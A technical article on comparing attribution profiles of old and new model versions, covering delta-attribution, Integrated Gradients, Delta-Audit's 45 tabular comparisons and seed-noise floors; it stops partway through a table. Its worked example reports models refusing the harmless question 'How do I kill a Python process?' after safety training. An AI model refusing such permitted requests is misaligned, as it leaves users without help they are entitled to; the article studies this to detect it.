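# Using attribution statistics to detect behavioral change between model versions

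## What an attribution profile is and how two versions are compared

Attribution methods belong to interpretability research, which studies how trained machine learning models arrive at their outputs. An attribution method takes a model, an input and one of the model's outputs, and assigns each part of the input a number, called its attribution, that measures how much the part contributed to that output. The parts may be words of a prompt, regions of an image or columns of a table. Researchers developed these methods to explain single predictions, but attributions summarised over many inputs describe what a model generally relies on. Such a summary is an attribution profile, and comparing the profiles of an old and a new version of a model is one way to find out what an update changed.

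Developers update models in several ways. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as medical questions and answers. Safety training is fine-tuning that targets the model's conduct. Developers train the model on refusals of dangerous requests, or reward answers that reviewers judge safe. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, usually because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. When developers rerun their tests after an update, the scores may barely change.

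A stable accuracy score is weak evidence that a model still works the same way. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers that both recognised horses very accurately on a standard photo collection. A deep neural network relied on the horse and rider, while an older model relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older model's prediction of "horse" but barely affected the network's. Adding the tag to a photo of a Ferrari changed the older model's prediction from "car" to "horse". These were two different models, but an update could also switch a model from one strategy to the other, and accuracy would hold up as long as the test photos carried the tags. A cue that predicts the label but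 has nothing to do with the task is called a shortcut. Newer classifiers use shortcuts too. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) altered eyebrows, facial expression and sunlight in portraits, which made a glasses detector less confident or changed its prediction.

Running an attribution method on the new version alone does not settle what the update did. As Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, a single version gives no way to separate the reliance that the update introduced from the reliance that was there before. The obvious remedy is subtraction. If φᴬᵢ(x) is the attribution of part i of input x in the old version A, and φᴮᵢ(x) the same quantity in the new version B, the delta-attribution is

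Δφᵢ(x) = φᴮᵢ(x) − φᴬᵢ(x).

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) built a set of comparison statistics on this difference in *Delta-Audit*. What the difference means depends on how the attributions were produced, and most of the problems come from that step.

### Three formulas

The target score, f(x), is the number that the attributions explain, such as the log-probability that a language model begins its reply with a refusal. The baseline, b, is a neutral input that stands for the absence of information. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compares the common formulas, three of which matter most here. A forward pass runs the model once from input to output, and a backward pass computes the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to a small change in each part of the input.

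| Method | Attribution of part i | Cost for one input | Do the scores sum to f(x) − f(b)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with bᵢ in place of xᵢ) | One forward pass, plus one more per part | Not in general |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ | One forward and one backward pass | Not in general |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα | One forward and one backward pass per step, often 20 to 300 steps | Yes, up to numerical error |

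Occlusion is the most literal of these methods. It removes one part of the input and measures how far the score falls. When parts work together, it miscounts their total effect. Let f be the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero and the input (1, 3). Removing either number drops the score from 1 to 0, so each receives an attribution of 1. The attributions total 2, though the score changed by only 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, notes that its method gives the whole 1 to the first number, the smaller one. Methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, would give each number a half. The paper acknowledges that the preference between these two answers is "somewhat subjective".

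Gradient times input has a different weakness, which the same paper illustrates with a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns the input no contribution, although the input raised the score from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline, x = 0, to the input. The slope is 1 over the first half of that line and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the score.

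The guarantee that the scores add up to f(x) − f(b) is called completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the gradient along a path gives the change in f between its ends. In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, and advised users to check the scores' total against f(x) − f(b) each time.

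Attributions fail that check on some current architectures. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks changes abruptly as the input moves along the path, and gradients do not capture these changes. With 200 steps, the sum of the attributions differed from the score change by a median of 47%. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the error to 17%. The rankings were still informative, since deleting tokens in order of attribution worked better than deleting them at random for 91% of the outputs tested. A failed check therefore casts more doubt on the sizes of the attributions than on their order, which matters for the choice of comparison statistic below.

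Computation is the other practical limit, since comparing two versions doubles it. Integrated Gradients with 100 steps, on 256 prompts and two versions, takes 51,200 forward passes and as many backward passes. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs far fewer. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the prompt tokens under study replaced by the end-of-sequence token. It then works backward using secant slopes, where each slope is the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input. On the flat function above, the secant slope is (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives 1 in a single step. Two forward passes and one reverse pass yield a signed score for every token, and the scores sum to the measured difference between the two runs. On the language model Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best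 in one deletion test on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace, an older method, did better on the three retrieval tasks that asked for two, four or eight different keys hidden among distractors, while DeltaTrace did better on the three that asked for several values of a single key.

### Sensitivity is a different question

A gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, while attribution measures how much each input contributed to the actual output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the resulting $115,000 and the second contributes $10,000. The first investment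 correctly ranks higher by attribution, and the second by sensitivity.

The distinction also applies to updates. If a new version doubled the second coefficient to 20, the second investment's contribution would rise by 10,000 dollars for this saver but stay at zero for a saver who never bought it. A change in the model can therefore leave every attribution the same if the inputs tested don't involve the part that changed.

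### What both versions must share

Comparing two versions requires first choosing a target score, a baseline and a probe set, which is the fixed set of inputs used for the comparison. If any of these differs between the versions, the difference affects the delta-attribution and looks like a change in the model.

The choice of target score affects the attributions. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. The target score can be the logit, the probability or the logarithm of the probability. Nguyen tried all three on the same tokens in answers to 120 factual questions, with the same model and all other settings fixed, and compared the resulting rankings of prompt tokens. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical order. The logit depends on the chosen token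 alone, while the log-probability also depends on the logits of the other possible tokens. An auditor who used the logit for version A and the log-probability for version B would find a large shift even if the two versions were identical.

The output also has to be the same. If each version writes its own reply, the two sets of attributions explain different texts. To avoid this, one response is fixed and both versions score it. Hemmat and Fatemi do the equivalent for classifiers by taking the class that version B predicts and computing attributions for that class in both versions. When they used version A's predicted class instead, the attribution changes matched the output changes less well, so the choice of class is worth stating.

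When a model generates text, each word it has already written is also an input to the next, so the analyst must also decide whether to score those words. In Nguyen's experiment, they received 29% of the total attribution, more than the 25% that went to the user's question. Excluding them from attribution also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens (the correlation with the earlier ranking was 0.63). If the aim is to find what in the prompt drives a reply, the generated words should stay in the input but receive no score.

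Researchers disagree about how much the baseline matters. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for vision and, for text, setting every embedding (the vector that represents a token inside the model) to zero. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that ordinary language models have not learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information, so the baseline is just a strange input. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found that the choice hardly affected results for a text classifier and that zero did best, but it would be rash to assume the same for a chat model. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for linear models, the baseline used in a deletion test determines which attribution method scores best.

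For comparing versions there is a further consequence, which follows from completeness. Subtract the sum for A from the sum for B and the result is

Σ Δφᵢ(x) = [f_B(x) − f_A(x)] − [f_B(b) − f_A(b)].

The second bracket is the change in the baseline's own score. Suppose safety training raised a model's tendency to refuse by the same amount on every prompt, including an empty one. The two brackets would cancel, so every delta-attribution could be zero and the profile would not show that the model now refuses far more often. Reporting f(b) for both versions reveals this change and takes little extra computation.

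The probe set determines what the comparison can find. Photos of cars and trains, for example, would not reveal the horse classifier's reliance on source tags. Both versions must also be run on the same inputs. If A were profiled on last year's prompts and B on this year's, the comparison would mix changes in the model with changes in the prompts. Hemmat and Fatemi use up to 256 held-out test inputs per dataset.

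### From scores to a profile

Two hundred prompts produce two hundred lists of scores, which vary in length. Turning these lists into a profile requires some decisions, and each decision discards some information.

Words and pixels do not line up from one input to the next as table columns do, so they need to be grouped. For a network learning the arcade game Breakout, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped pixels by game object (ball, paddle, tunnel) and divided the mean relevance of each object's pixels by the mean over the whole frame. The ratios show that during training the network relied first on the ball, then increasingly on the paddle, and finally on the corners, where a player can dig a tunnel behind the wall. This is a comparison of attribution profiles across versions of one model. For prompts, the natural groups are segments. Nguyen's breakdown gave 25% to the question, 10% to the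 system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 36% to the formatting tokens of the chat template. Much of that 36% fell on the token that marks the beginning of the text, which receives attribution despite carrying no content. Leaving such tokens out is reasonable, provided they are left out for both versions.

A positive attribution means that a part raised the target score, and a negative one means that it lowered the score. If "Python" scores −1.8 and "process" scores +0.3, the phrase scores −1.5 when the signs are kept and 2.1 when absolute values are taken before adding. Signed scores can cancel inside a group or across prompts. Taking absolute values first prevents this, but it removes the distinction between evidence for a refusal and evidence against one.

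Dividing the absolute scores by their total turns them into shares, which makes prompts with large and small scores comparable. It also removes information about the scores' overall size, so the shares would stay the same if version B doubled every attribution.

The last step is averaging, and the average may not describe any actual input. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a ship classifier that relies on the wheelhouse in one photo, the sails in another and the bow in a third. The averaged map highlights the centre of the image. Extreme inputs can also dominate an average, so *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks the regions within each image and then averages the ranks.

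### Statistics for the comparison

Five statistics recur in this literature. In the table, p and q are the absolute shares of versions A and B, and m is their average, (p + q)/2.

| Statistic | Definition | Value if nothing changed | Changes that leave it where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 size of the delta-attribution | Σ abs(Δφᵢ) | 0 | None |
| Cosine similarity | Σ φᴬᵢφᴮᵢ divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths | 1 | Multiplying all scores by one positive number |
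| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | 1 | Anything that preserves the order |
| Top-k overlap | Parts in both top-k lists divided by parts in either | 1 | Anything that keeps the same parts in the top k |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ) | 0 | Rescaling all scores; flipping signs |

Pearson correlation measures linear correlation, and tied values share their average rank, as in the definition in *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026). With natural logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is measured in nats and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693. Hemmat and Fatemi compute the L1 size on each input and then average the results. Averaging first would be a mistake for most purposes, because a rise of 1 on one prompt and a fall of 1 on another would average to no change.

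Rank statistics are popular because they ignore differences of scale, but several papers have found them unreliable for attributions. Most tokens in a long prompt have scores close to zero, and the order among them is nearly arbitrary. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) shows that tiny differences between nearly equal scores can severely distort a rank correlation, and recommends Pearson correlation on the scores themselves. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares attributions between language models, likewise finds squared Pearson correlation more stable than Spearman when many scores are near zero. Rank-biased overlap is a compromise that compares two rankings but gives more weight to agreement near the top.

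*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) applies rank-biased overlap to a base model and its fine-tuned successor. It treats low agreement as a fault of the attribution method, on the grounds that a passage that contributes to the answer still contributes after the model has learned the same fact in training, so its attribution should not change. This conflicts with the premise of attribution-based comparison, under which someone auditing an update would take the same low number as a sign that the model now relies less on the passage. The overlap alone cannot show which interpretation is right, but a deletion test can help. Bau Lab's course page *Week 7* recommends this test for single models, to check whether removing high-scoring parts changes the output more than removing low-scoring parts. Run on both versions, the test shows whether removing the passage changes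 the new version's output less than the old version's.

It is harder to judge whether a difference is large. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) compared models fine-tuned in three ways on building regulations. Attributions from LoRA and QLoRA, which train only a small set of added weights, had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with each other and about 0.29 with those from full fine-tuning. The gap suggests that the training method affects which words the model relies on, but 0.45 is also far from 1, and retraining with only the random seed changed would move the scores too. Without measuring that noise floor, it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the training method.

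### A worked example

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a running program. *XSTest* (2023), a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, made this kind of question a standard test of over-refusal, and explains the refusals as overfitting to single words. Training data can change whether a model refuses. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), one fine-tune of Llama-2-7B refuses the question as a request for help with illegal or harmful activities, while another, trained to reflect on requests first, explains the command. A model still refuses the question outright in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026).

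In a hypothetical example, version A is a model before a round of safety training and version B is the model after it. The target score is the log-odds that the reply begins with a refusal. This score is zero at the baseline, and each part of the prompt adds its own separate contribution, so occlusion and Integrated Gradients give the same numbers.

| Part of the prompt | Version A | Version B | Delta-attribution | Share in A | Share in B |
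|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | +2.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| "Python process" | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 41.7% | 13.9% |
| The rest | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Target score | 0.6 | 2.6 | +2.0 | | |

The probability of refusal rises from about 65% to about 93%. The L1 size of the delta-attribution is 1.0 + 1.0 + 0 = 2.0, and the cosine between the two sets of scores is 0.89. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each version's shares with their average, which is 69.4%, 27.8% and 2.8%. Version A diverges from that average by 0.045 nats and version B by 0.056 nats, and the mean of the two is about 0.050 nats.

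The rank order, however, is the same in both versions. By signed score, the order is "kill", the rest, "Python process". By absolute score, it is "kill", "Python process", the rest. Spearman correlation and top-k overlap for every k are therefore 1 with either score, and an audit that relied on ranks would detect no change.

The signed scores show that "Python process" had been counting against refusal. Half of the rise in the target score comes from the larger contribution of "kill" and half from the loss of this opposing effect. The shares also detect the change, but the fall in "Python process" from 42% to 14% could be misread as the model learning to ignore an unimportant phrase. This distinction would matter when choosing training examples to repair the model.

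Besides attributions, a model's activations, weights, and outputs can also provide evidence about an update. Activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer for a given input, can reveal changes in internal features that no single word in the prompt accounts for. Weights, the parameters that training adjusts, can be subtracted directly, old model from new, without running any prompts. Outputs, such as replies and refusal rates, measure the behavior itself and require no access to the model's internals, but on their own they don't show which part of the prompt caused the behavior.

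## Small models with known updates: from production monitoring to Delta-Audit

Companies that run models in production already compare attribution profiles, but they do it to catch possible drops in accuracy rather than to audit updates. A model that scores loan applications may stay the same for months while the applicants change, and the correct answers that would reveal a drop in accuracy often arrive late. Monitoring services therefore watch for signs they can measure without the correct answers, such as a change in attributions.

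Amazon had been running such a service for more than two years when Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022) described it in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*. The service uses SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values. It ranks the table columns, or features, by their attributions on the training data, ranks them again on live data, and compares the two rankings by normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that engineers also use to grade search results:

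DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / iDCG

Here f′ᵢ is the feature in position i of the live ranking, and a(f′ᵢ) is its attribution on the training data. The ideal value, iDCG, is the same sum with the features in their training order. The logarithm divides the attributions in the first three positions by 1, 1.58 and 2, so features lower in the ranking count for less. An NDCG of 1 means the order has not changed, and the service raises an alert if it falls below 0.9.

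Suppose a loan model has training attributions of 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.2 for age. The ideal sum is 0.5 + 0.3/1.58 + 0.2/2 = 0.789. If debt overtakes income on live data, the sum falls to 0.715 and the NDCG is 0.91, which doesn't raise an alert even though the model's most important feature has changed. Completely reversing the order gives an NDCG of 0.81, which does raise an alert. The live attributions affect the NDCG only through their order. Income could fall from 0.5 to 0.36, with debt at 0.33 and age at 0.31, and the NDCG would still be 1.

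In production monitoring, the model stays fixed while the data change, whereas a version audit compares different models on the same data. For example, in a linear model with independent features, the Shapley attribution for feature i is aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean. Monitoring detects changes in this value caused by xᵢ, while an audit detects those caused by aᵢ. The same statistics can be used for both, but evidence about how well they work in monitoring only partly applies to audits.

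### Attributions and performance can move separately

*Explanation Shift*, by Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), argues for monitoring attributions instead of inputs or predictions. The method computes attributions for held-out data from the training period and for new data, then trains a second classifier to tell which dataset each example's attributions came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is using its features as before.

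The method can detect changes that simpler checks miss. In one experiment, a model had learned the product of two features, and the researchers raised the correlation between those features from 0 to 0.2 without changing either feature's distribution. With 50,000 samples, tests on each feature separately showed no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The method also does not flag irrelevant changes. When the researchers shifted a feature that had no bearing on the outcome, the attributions did not differ.

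They trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict long commutes and ran it on 2018 data from other states. The attributions differed most for Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status. In a later thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) applies the same kind of test to two social groups instead of two periods. The test could also compare the attributions of two model versions, but unlike the delta-attribution, it would ignore which scores belong to the same input.

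Attributions can shift without predictions getting worse. Mougan and colleagues show this with a model that adds two numbers. In training, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The first number's attribution rises by 1 on average and the second's falls by 1, but the distribution of the sums stays the same. If the true outcome is still the sum, the model is just as accurate as before. Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot predict a loss of performance.

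Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, arguing that it is unclear when a change in attributions reliably signals worse performance. They corrupted images with fog, speckles and other faults, matched each corrupted image to its likely original, and measured how much each pixel's attribution differed. They then restored groups of pixels to see which ones had caused the errors. Across four datasets and eight kinds of corruption, the correlation between the attribution differences and the actual changes in performance ranged from −0.01 to 0.32, mostly close to zero. Their own method, which attributes the estimated loss instead of the prediction, had correlations from 0.25 to 0.82. The choice of target score again makes a large difference. To find which features made a model worse, it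 is better to attribute the error, which requires correct answers or a way to estimate them.

Performance can also fall while the attribution rankings stay the same. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) trained tree-based models for *FMMO*, added noise to the test data and compared the highest-ranked features before and after. On synthetic data, one model's ROC AUC (a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.947 to 0.846, yet its top five features and their order stayed the same. On consumer spending data, another model's AUC fell slightly, from 0.870 to 0.866, but only one of its top three features kept its rank.

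The most worrying case uses COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset. Noise in age and race raised the false positive rate from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Age was not among the top five features before or after, so a check on only those five could not detect a change in age.

Zafar and colleagues propose combining attributions with other detectors and raising an alert if any of them detects a change. In their main comparison, the alert went off in all 22 tests, including one where the AUC fell from 0.8700 to 0.8699, so it didn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. They acknowledge that the risk of false alarms needs more testing.

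Retraining combines the two settings, because the data and the model both change. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) used a fraud dataset and an isolation forest, a model that flags transactions that a few random splits can separate from the rest. For each transaction, the study replaced the five features ranked highest by the old model's attributions with typical values and measured how far a retrained model's score moved. The score moved 23% to 28% less than when the five features came from the retrained model's own attributions. The old attributions were still far better than a random choice of features, which moved the score about a fourteenth as much or less. The gap between the old and new attributions did not widen over four successive periods, as it might have if drift in the data were the main cause. Isolation forests choose their splits at random, so even two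 forests trained on the same data would differ somewhat, and that difference probably accounts for part of the gap.

### Forty-five updates

Delta-Audit keeps the data fixed and changes only the model. Hemmat and Fatemi used three small datasets from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning: Breast Cancer (569 cases, 30 features), Wine (178 cases, 13 features) and Digits (1,797 images of 64 pixels each). They trained five families of model on 80% of each dataset and compared the versions on the remaining 20%. For each family they chose three updates, each changing one setting, which gave 45 comparisons across the three datasets.

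Logistic regression scores an input by a weighted sum of its features. A support vector classifier (SVC) draws a boundary between classes, and its kernel determines what shapes the boundary can take. Random forests average the predictions of many randomized decision trees, while gradient boosting adds small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. K-nearest neighbours (kNN) classifies an input by a vote among the k most similar training cases.

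The attributions come from occlusion, with each feature's training average, or a mix of average and median, as the baseline, and they explain the class that version B predicts. Besides the size of the delta-attribution and the change in ranks and shares, the paper defines two measures that link attributions to outputs. With Δf(x) = f_B(x) − f_A(x),

BAC = correlation over inputs of Σ abs(Δφⱼ(x)) with abs(Δf(x))

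DCE = average over inputs of abs(Σ Δφⱼ(x) − Δf(x))

Behaviour-Attribution Coupling (BAC) is high when the inputs whose attributions changed most are also those whose scores changed most. Delta Conservation Error (DCE) is the gap between the summed attribution change and the score change. Suppose version A adds two numbers and version B multiplies them, with a baseline of zero and the input (2, 3). Occlusion gives A attributions of 2 and 3, and gives B attributions of 6 and 6, because setting either factor to zero makes the product zero. The attribution changes are 4 and 3, which sum to 7, but the score rises by only 1, from 5 to 6. The DCE is 7 − 1 = 6, so interactions between features can produce a large DCE.

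Logistic regression has no such interactions, and its attributions add up to f(x) − f(b). So its DCE is the size of the change in the baseline's score, which the previous section recommended reporting separately.

The table gives each family's averages over nine comparisons, with standard deviations.

| Family | Updates from A to B | L1 size | DCE | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Stronger regularization; L2 to L1 penalty; another solver | 4.24 ± 3.67 | 0.53 ± 0.77 | 0.39 ± 0.40 |
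| SVC | Radial to linear kernel; gamma "scale" to "auto"; cubic to radial kernel | 2.19 ± 4.00 | 0.94 ± 2.15 | 0.44 ± 0.46 |
| Random forest | 100 to 300 trees; unlimited depth to 5; square-root to log2 feature rule | 36.23 ± 25.94 | 29.61 ± 21.20 | 0.81 ± 0.32 |
| Gradient boosting | Learning rate 0.1 to 0.05; 100 to 200 trees; depth 3 to 5 | 9.30 ± 5.96 | 5.00 ± 3.38 | 0.17 ± 0.39 |
| kNN | 5 to 10 neighbours; equal to distance-based votes; another search algorithm | 19.36 ± 29.26 | 17.97 ± 27.20 | 0.42 ± 0.37 |

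Hemmat and Fatemi emphasise their strongest individual results. Replacing the cubic kernel with a radial one on Breast Cancer gave a BAC of 0.998, and changing the forest's feature rule on Digits gave 0.997. The average BAC over all 45 comparisons is about 0.45. For gradient boosting on Wine, one update scored 0.04 and another −0.04.

The largest Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.357, about half the maximum, for deeper gradient-boosted trees on Breast Cancer. The next largest was 0.179, for the logistic regression that switched to an L1 penalty on the same data. This makes sense because an L1 penalty tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model. These cases suggest that the divergence detects real redistribution, at least when the update is drastic.

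Some of the other results depend heavily on the dataset. Wine has only 13 features, so even a attribution change spread evenly over all of them would put 77% of the total in any ten. In several Wine comparisons, the ten features with the largest changes held all of the change, which the paper presents as evidence of focused updates. The small number of features also limits how low top-ten overlap can go. Two lists of ten drawn from 13 features must share at least seven, so the overlap cannot fall below 7/13, or 0.54.

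The L1 sizes are also hard to compare between families, because the target scores have different units. Logistic regression, SVC and gradient boosting output a margin, which the audit uses directly. Random forests and kNN output only probabilities, which the audit converts to log-odds, with a constant of 10⁻⁹ to avoid infinite values. The score is 20.7 if all five neighbours agree and 2.2 if nine out of ten agree, so a single neighbour with a different label can move it by more than 18. Forests and kNN have the largest average changes in the table, which may be largely because log-odds change so steeply near probabilities of 0 and 1. Almost all of the kNN average comes from the one update that raised the number of neighbours from 5 to 10.

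### Updates that changed nothing

Five comparisons had a DCE of exactly zero and identical top-ten lists, but in all five the settings make the two versions the same function. Hemmat and Fatemi call these updates "cosmetic" and treat them as controls that show the audit reports no change when an update is minor.

Three of them are the kNN comparisons in which only the search algorithm changed, one for each dataset. Delta-Audit's documentation lists the two settings as "auto" and "ball_tree". Both find the exact nearest neighbours and differ only in speed, so except when there are ties, both versions count the votes of the same five neighbours.

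The fourth is the SVC on Breast Cancer with a different setting for gamma, which controls how far each training case's influence reaches. In scikit-learn, "scale" sets gamma to 1 / (number of features × variance of the data), and "auto" sets it to 1 / (number of features). The audit standardises every feature to a variance of 1 before training, so both settings give 1/30. On Digits they differ slightly because some edge pixels are blank in every image, so their variance stays at zero.

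The fifth is the random forest on Wine. The feature rule sets how many randomly chosen features each split may consider, and scikit-learn rounds the result down. The square root of 13 is 3.6 and its base-2 logarithm is 3.7, so both rules give 3. With the same random seed, the two forests are identical tree by tree. Breast Cancer has 30 features, so the rules give 5 and 4, and switching between them produced an L1 change of 54.14.

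A difference of zero between two copies of one function is a useful check on the software, but it doesn't measure the noise floor, because nothing was retrained in a way that could vary. Delta-Audit's *Frequently Asked Questions* attribute a DCE of zero to perfect conservation, very small changes or numerical precision, and do not mention identical functions. The identical forests also distort the average BAC for random forests, which is 0.81 with that pair and about 0.91 without it. The published figures add up only if the pair counts as a BAC of 0, although a correlation is undefined when nothing varies.

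The Wine SVC with the gamma update is even stranger. Both settings should give a gamma of 1/13, yet its BAC of 0.956 is among the five highest. The paper attributes this to large structural changes, but the most likely explanation is rounding. If the computed variance differs from 1 in the sixteenth decimal place, the two versions differ very slightly, and a correlation can be high even when the numbers are tiny.

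### How much a high BAC proves

BAC is a correlation, so multiplying every attribution change by the same positive factor would leave it unchanged. It therefore needs to be read alongside the L1 size. Limiting the forest's depth gave a BAC of 0.98 and an L1 size of 10.93 on Wine, compared with 0.94 and 78.55 on Breast Cancer.

Part of the correlation also follows from the definition of occlusion. If x₋ⱼ is the input with feature j replaced by its baseline, subtracting version A's occlusion scores from version B's gives

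Δφⱼ(x) = Δf(x) − Δf(x₋ⱼ).

The score change Δf(x) appears in the attribution change of every feature, so inputs with a large score change tend to have large attribution changes too, even if the differences are rounding errors. The near-zero results for gradient boosting show that this does not guarantee a high BAC, since the second term can offset the first. Still, this tendency makes a BAC of 0.998 only weak evidence that the attributions explain the update.

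Neither BAC nor DCE tests whether attribution changes are assigned to the right features. Both depend on sums over features, so neither would change if a programming error swapped the attribution changes of two columns. Detecting such an error would require an update whose effect on particular features is known beforehand, and none of the 45 comparisons contains a planted fault of that kind.

Growing the forest from 100 to 300 trees is the closest thing in the data to a measurement of noise. The extra trees are built by the same rules from the same data, so the update mainly averages out more of the randomness. It still produced L1 changes of 38.79 on Breast Cancer, 43.01 on Digits and 29.76 on Wine. The change on Wine is almost three times the change from limiting the depth of the trees, which alters what each tree can learn. The log-odds probably exaggerate these numbers, since a unanimous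 vote of 100 trees gives log-odds of 20.7 and a vote of 299 out of 300 gives 5.7. Whatever the cause, an L1 change of 30 in this set-up is not evidence that a forest has started to rely on different features.

Hemmat and Fatemi suggest thresholds as engineering defaults for small tabular models. They class an update as "behaviour-aligned" if BAC exceeds 0.6 and the L1 size is medium or large. They advise deploying such an update if accuracy improves and a short human check finds nothing wrong. Adding trees counts as behaviour-aligned on all three datasets, with BAC values of 0.69, 0.89 and 0.90. An update is "risky" if BAC is below 0.2 with a medium or large L1 size, or if the Jensen-Shannon divergence exceeds 0.15. A "benign" update must also have a BAC below 0.2, so the Wine SVC would not qualify even though its two versions should be the same function.

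All of the comparisons used one random seed, 42, both to split the data into training and test sets and to train the models. Wine's test set has only about 36 cases, so another split could change a correlation noticeably. The standard deviations in the table show how the results vary between updates and datasets, not how any one result would vary with another seed. Repeating the comparisons with other seeds would be quick, since Delta-Audit gives a run time of 10 to 30 minutes for the full benchmark on an ordinary computer and explains how to change the seed.

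## Retraining with only the random seed changed

A random seed determines a training run's arbitrary choices, such as a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Two models that differ only in their seed are, for most purposes, the same version. The difference between their attribution profiles is therefore the noise floor, and a new version's profile is evidence of a change only if it differs from the old version's by more than that. The noise floor can be high for neural networks, partly because the labels a classifier assigns barely constrain its gradients.

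### Identical labels, different gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two classifiers with two classes can give every input the same label and still have unrelated gradients. For any classifier that assigns labels by the sign of a score, and any unrelated function g that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that assigns the same labels but has the gradient of g almost everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary.

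The proof constructs the second classifier by dividing the input space into regions where the first classifier's label is constant. In a positive region, the new score is g minus its lowest value plus a small constant c, so it is always above zero. In a negative region, it is g minus its highest value minus c, so it is always below zero. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, so the new score has the same gradient as g. The score would jump at the boundary, so inside the strip the construction multiplies it by a factor that shrinks to zero at the boundary.

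Suppose the old model labels an input by the sign of x₁, and let g = sin(x₂) and c = 0.1. The new score is sin(x₂) + 1.1 where x₁ is positive and sin(x₂) − 1.1 where it is negative. Every label stays the same, but outside the strip the gradient with respect to x₁ is now zero. A gradient-based profile would show a complete switch from x₁ to x₂.

So a profile can change while behavior on the probe set, measured by labels, stays the same. Comparing scores as well would reveal the difference in this example, but not always, because two functions can have the same values at 256 points and different slopes there. Integrated Gradients and occlusion are less prone to this problem than raw gradients. With a baseline at (−1, 0) and an input at (1, 0), both give x₁ an attribution of 2.2, the full change in the score. But if the baseline is on the same side of the boundary as the input, they too can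 give x₁ an attribution of zero.

The theorem shows only that such pairs of models exist. To see what training produces, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the starting weights. They then compared the gradients of 24 of these networks on the same test inputs. In separate runs, they left out one training example instead. The table gives average Spearman correlations, and its last column gives the share of the five highest-ranked features that two models had in common.

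| Dataset | Different inputs, same model | Same input, new seed | Same input, one example left out | Top five shared, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 27% |
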